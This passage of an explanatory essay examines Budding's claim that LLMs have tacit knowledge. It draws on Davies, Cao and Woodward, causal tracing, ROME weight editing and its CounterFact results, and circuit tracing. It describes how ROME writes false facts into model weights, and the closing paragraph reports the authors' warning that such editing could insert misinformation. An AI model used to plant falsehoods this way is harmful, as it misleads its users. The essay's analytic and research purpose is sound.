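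Schröder also objects that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. On Davies's view, both fail the criterion, the table because each input has its own entry and the network because its inputs share no property. This is counterintuitive, since a trained network can often answer new questions and a plain table cannot. Schröder modifies the account of causal systematicity to avoid this result. Budding's weaker constraint also avoids it, because it admits LLMs and her version of causal systematicity still excludes a network that has memorised separate pairs, so the criticism gives her a reason to depart from Davies.

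A table is harder to exclude if it stores a thousand prompts with their answers and responds to a new prompt by finding the nearest stored one in vector space. It can handle many paraphrases and it relies on closeness, so only causal systematicity rules it out, because changing one entry affects only the prompts nearest to that entry. A table with a single entry for each landmark, used for every prompt about that landmark, would pass that test too. It is hard to say how Budding's toy network differs from such a table. This may not matter for a single fact, because storing the fact once and using it everywhere could be all that tacit knowledge of it requires. It matters more for a rule like subject–verb agreement, which has to cover combinations of words that the system has never seen.

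### The dispute over the word "knowledge"

Budding keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies and the technical literature use it, though she acknowledges it is controversial. Philosophers often associate knowledge with justified true belief, and knowing the capital of France in this sense requires a concept of France and of a capital, but a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it. Evans also argued that tacit knowledge is not belief, because a person can use a belief for many purposes, while tacit knowledge of grammar serves only to produce and understand sentences. Budding sets these debates aside and limits her claim to the role tacit knowledge might play in explaining what an LLM does.

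Budding warns that a model might learn from stereotypes that doctors are typically male. If one mechanism applied this to every sentence about doctors, the model could meet all three constraints, but few people would call the result knowledge. Evans's argument, however, is weaker for facts than for grammar. A chatbot can state where the Eiffel Tower is and use that fact to plan a walk or write a quiz question, so only the way the model stores the fact is tacit.

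Others deny that LLMs know anything. Goddu, Noë and Thompson wrote *LLMs don't know anything* in 2024 in reply to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had proposed that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge" and possibly knowledge of the world. Goddu and colleagues argue that LLMs are tools, like a map or an abacus. On their view, a map does not know the way home, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. They also argue that prediction cannot provide an understanding of causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them.

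The comparison with tools does not refute Budding's causal claim. A pocket calculator arguably meets Davies's constraints for addition, since its inputs stand for numbers and one circuit handles every sum. If a calculator doesn't know arithmetic, then meeting the constraints is not enough for knowledge in the ordinary sense, but Budding never says that it is. The argument about prediction has weakened as training methods have changed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the theorem-proving system AlphaProof learned by reinforcement from some eighty million mathematical statements, with a proof checker verifying each proof. That is closer to learning from the outcomes of one's actions, which is how Goddu and colleagues define instrumental knowledge. They could still object that AlphaProof is not an agent and performs tasks set by its makers.

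Collins and Thorne use "tacit knowledge" in a different, social sense. For a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. One called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the paper struck them as a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this kind of judgement largely through conversation in closed groups of experts, which LLMs cannot currently access.

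This argument is compatible with Budding's, although Chuma and colleagues present it as a reply to Budding. Budding asks whether a mechanism inside a model functions as a rule, while Collins and Thorne ask where expert judgement comes from. A model could have a single mechanism for the location of the Eiffel Tower and still be unable to tell which physics papers specialists ignore.

Chuma and colleagues also relate Budding's account to VaCoAl, a computer memory they designed. As a counterpart to her notion, they call information structurally tacit if it shapes what a system retrieves or infers without being a proposition the system can state. In VaCoAl, different records can collide at the same address. If the system tolerates these collisions, a confidence score emerges that ranks direct paths through the records above others. Making everything explicit by repairing every collision lets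 people audit each step exactly, but it removes this ranking. Tacit knowledge in Budding's sense differs because finding a causal common factor does not stop it from working. VaCoAl is also an engineered memory whose every operation can be inspected, so it extends her concept to a new kind of system but does not test whether LLMs have tacit knowledge.

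## Testing for tacit knowledge: the dissertation and the evidence

Budding's article sets conditions for tacit knowledge, and her dissertation is largely about how to check whether a real model meets them. She begins with the wider question of how to explain the behaviour of LLMs. She thinks researchers lack agreed terms, which makes it hard to compare their explanations or conclude anything about what the models can do. She takes a cognitivist approach, explaining linguistic behaviour by internal states such as mental representations. She therefore has to say when activity in a network is a representation and when a change to the network reveals a cause, and she draws on the philosophers Rosa Cao and James Woodward to do so.

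### Cao on representations, Woodward on causes

Neuroscientists often call a pattern of activity a representation because it varies with something in the world. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes this use of the word from a stricter one that requires the pattern to play a role, such as standing for something. For example, a pattern that appears in a network whenever a text mentions Paris would be a representation only in the looser sense if nothing later in the network used it.

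Cao's account, representational pragmatism, sets two conditions for calling a pattern in a network a representation. Researchers need a probe, some way of measuring the network, that lets them identify the pattern and find it again. They must also be able to manipulate the pattern and get effects that fit the role they have given it. If they say that it stands for Paris, changing it should change the model's output about Paris. Because of this second condition, they can't call just any convenient group of units a representation. Cao thinks there is no further fact about whether the pattern is a representation, so the answer can vary with the probe and with what the researchers want to explain.

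This is a stricter requirement than the one in the article, where a causal common factor did not have to mean anything to a human observer. The role has to be specified before anyone can check whether the effects fit it.

Woodward's account deals with causes. Woodward, in *Interventionism Defended*, restates his idea that causal claims are claims about what would happen under interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he sets four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y:

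- The intervention causes X to take its new value.
- It overrides whatever else normally sets X.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
- It is statistically independent of other causes of Y that bypass X.

X causes Y if some intervention of this kind on X would change Y.

Experimenters rarely manage this in a brain. The philosopher of neuroscience Craver writes in *To Better Twist the Lion's Tail* that "no real interventions are ideal", partly because the tools don't exist. An artificial network is easier to work on, since researchers can set any number in it exactly. But they may still not know whether the numbers they changed are the ones that encode the fact they are studying, and much of the dispute over the evidence is about this.

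In chapter 6, Budding evaluates two methods that explain LLMs through interventions. She concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge in current models. Her abstract does not name the methods. In the article, her main evidence was a single study from 2022.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a model recalls a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the clean run, the model answers "Seattle" and they record its internal activity. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. On the last run, they keep the noise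 but restore the recorded activity at one word and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity carries information the answer depends on.

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, already got right. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at this position (6.6 points at their peak, against 1.6 for attention). Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the sentence.

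The 6.6 points came from restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers together. Restoring just one generally did almost nothing, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers. Budding says that Meng and colleagues "seem to assume" that a fact is stored in a single layer, and warns that it might be spread over many. This is a little unfair, because they thought the middle layers' contributions add up, and conjectured that any one of these layers could hold a given fact.

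Tracing can also expose a bad reason for an answer. When GPT-2 XL predicted where Madame de Montesson had died, the word "Madame" mattered most. The model may have relied only on the French title, much as the horse classifier relied on a watermark.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To test their explanation, Meng and colleagues changed what the model recalls. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats one weight matrix in an MLP layer as a memory that turns keys into values. The key is a vector for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, averaged over several short lead-in texts. The value is a vector for what the model recalls about it. A computer searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model say the tower is in Rome. ROME then changes the matrix W so that the tower's key, k\*, produces v\*:

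W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*, as intended. C summarizes the keys from ordinary Wikipedia text and is included in the formula so that the edit changes the layer's other memories as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues made this edit in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. When given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model responded as if the tower were in Rome. When prompted about nearby sights, it listed places in Rome before mentioning the city.

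For a larger test, they built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert into the model. Generalization is the percentage of paraphrases for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer, still correct for those subjects, remains more probable. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave the Louvre in Paris. The comparison methods trained the model further on the new statement, with or without a limit on how much the weights could change.

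| Model | Method | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Further training | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Further training, limited | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Further training | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Further training, limited | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.1 | 78.9 |

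According to Budding, ROME's scores show the pattern that a causal common factor should produce. Editing a fact changes the model's answers to differently worded prompts about it, but leaves most answers about other subjects unchanged. She concludes that the edited MLP module works as "a kind of causal common factor".

She also notes that a fully systematic network would score 100% on both measures, and takes the shortfall as a reason for caution. Most of the shortfall in specificity existed before editing. GPT-2 XL originally preferred the right answer for only 78.1% of these prompts, and ROME lowered that by 2.7 points. The 96.4% score overstates generalization, because a paraphrase counts as a success however narrowly the new answer wins. On average, the new answer led the old one by 97.9 percentage points on the edited sentence and by 62.7 on paraphrases. Later layers might explain the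 gap, or the model might process different wordings through partly separate routes.

Budding mistakenly writes that Meng and colleagues analysed only GPT-J, "an early type of LLM". They did most of their analysis on GPT-2 XL, also edited GPT-2 Medium and Large, and ran causal tracing on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Her point about age still holds, since all these models are older than ChatGPT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extends ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, but that model is also small, with 2.8 billion parameters.

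### What exactly does the edit change?

An MLP module helps recall many facts, and Budding's definition rules out a component that also handles unrelated answers, so the whole module can't be the common factor. The key–value pair, which she also proposes, is a better candidate, though it too covers more than one fact. ROME makes the key from the subject alone, so the tower's height, architect and location all share the same key. Meng and colleagues try to keep the subject's other properties unchanged during an edit, but don't always succeed. After they made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as "a standard for Microsoft Office".

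Budding worries about a related problem, that one unit in a network often serves several functions. A made-up example shows how this could spoil an edit. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0). If the Brandenburg Gate's key is (0, 1), the two keys don't overlap, and editing the tower's location doesn't change the gate's value. If the gate's key is (0.6, 0.8), its value shifts by 60% of the change to the tower's value. A network with heavily overlapping keys might have no clean common factor.

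The most serious counter-evidence she cites comes from Peter Hase and colleagues, who replicated the study in 2023 and found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. Budding takes this to mean that tracing might not reliably locate causal common factors. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a given fact would explain some of the result, but it also makes the idea of a fact's location much vaguer.

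Woodward's conditions help show what may have gone wrong. An intervention on the stored fact should affect the answer only through that fact. But ROME searches for any value that makes the model output "Rome", and the easiest one to find may push the answer towards "Rome" strongly enough to override a memory of Paris that survives elsewhere. Such an override could work from many places, including ones that never held the original fact.

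An override does not work just anywhere in the network, though. When Meng and colleagues instead edited the attention layers near the end, the model learned to repeat the new statement but failed completely on paraphrases. Even an override has to act at a stage of processing that all the different wordings share, and a shared stage like this is much of what Budding is looking for.

CounterFact makes its paraphrases by putting the subject's name into different templates, so every paraphrase of the Eiffel Tower statement contains the words "Eiffel Tower". It is therefore not very surprising that the paraphrases produce similar keys and that the edit affects them similarly. A description that never names the tower would be a stricter test, but the generalization score doesn't include any. The study is decent evidence that a model handles different sentences about a named subject through a shared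 component, but weaker evidence that the component is organised by what the sentences mean, which is what Budding needs.

In a 2026 position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues raise the same kind of worry about the field as a whole. They criticise findings that don't generalise and causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence. On their account, an intervention supports a claim about how that edit affects some measure of behaviour, but concluding that "the model knows where the tower is" requires further assumptions.

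### If Paris moves, does the Louvre follow?

In the Cursor interview, Budding describes a harder test than paraphrase. A model edited to place Paris in Italy should also place the Louvre there. CounterFact penalises an edit that moves the Louvre, but this is consistent with Budding's test because the CounterFact edit moves only one other landmark out of Paris, not the city itself. Neither of the study's main scores measures whether a change spreads in the way Budding describes.

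The sample texts that Meng and colleagues published are mixed evidence. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it generated text that put the island near "the stunning Loch Lomond". But after they edited GPT-J to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, it generated text in which his parents came from Frankfurt and he himself "was born and raised in Hanover". The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark, which requires another edit.

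Roi Cohen and colleagues studied such "ripple effects" systematically in 2023, using about 5,000 edits. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for instance, the model should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The leading editing methods failed to update related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) suggests one reason, based on experiments with ROME and three later methods on a small two-layer transformer. Editing one fact also distorted the model's representations of other things and the structure it used to infer related facts.

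These results are clearer evidence against the editing methods than against the models. ROME ties its change to the key for "Paris", which the model computes at a particular layer when it processes that word. The prompt "The Louvre is in the country of" doesn't contain the word. To give the edited answer, the model would have to retrieve the fact that the Louvre is in Paris, and then look up Paris at the layer where the edit was made. If it does the second look-up somewhere else, or has stored "Louvre, France" as a separate fact, the edit has no effect. A model can also use a new fact more consistently when it is in the prompt than when an editor has written it into the weights, so the model must have some of the connections Budding is asking about.

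Evidence from a newer model is more encouraging for her. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing, which maps how internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) affect one another on a given prompt. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin" they found features for Texas, which the prompt did not mention. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

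This is closer to the Paris test than anything in the ROME study. The researchers changed an intermediate fact, and the answer that depended on it changed to match. They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that did not pass through Texas. Budding contrasts a network that connects its facts with one that has memorised its answers, but this model seems to do both for the same question. Her framework can accommodate this if tacit knowledge comes in degrees, but Davies's definition doesn't obviously allow for that, because it requires a common factor that is either present or absent. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

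### Budding's position on labels and uses

Like Budding's work, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) examines what causal experiments show about the representations inside LLMs. Budding stands out for how little she claims in public. In her November 2025 interview with Cursor, she asked researchers to justify their claims before applying labels, and described tacit knowledge as a limited kind of knowledge. She called the dissertation a beginning and said "you could write an entire dissertation just on" the conditions for a truly causal intervention.

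In the article, Budding suggests that researchers who find these structures could alter them to counteract bias, misinformation and hallucination (a model's confident false statements). If a single component makes the model assume that doctors are men, one change could correct every sentence about doctors, while retraining on examples might correct only some. If the assumption has many separate causes, fixing one would leave the others in place, so it would help to know in advance which kind of structure the model has.

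ROME is not ready for that job. Meng and colleagues designed it to study how models store facts, working on one fact at a time, and found that even a successfully edited model still produces plausible details that have no basis. A causal common factor also works the same way whether the information it holds is true or false, as the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome shows. Meng and colleagues warn that someone could use direct editing to put misinformation into a model as easily as to remove it.
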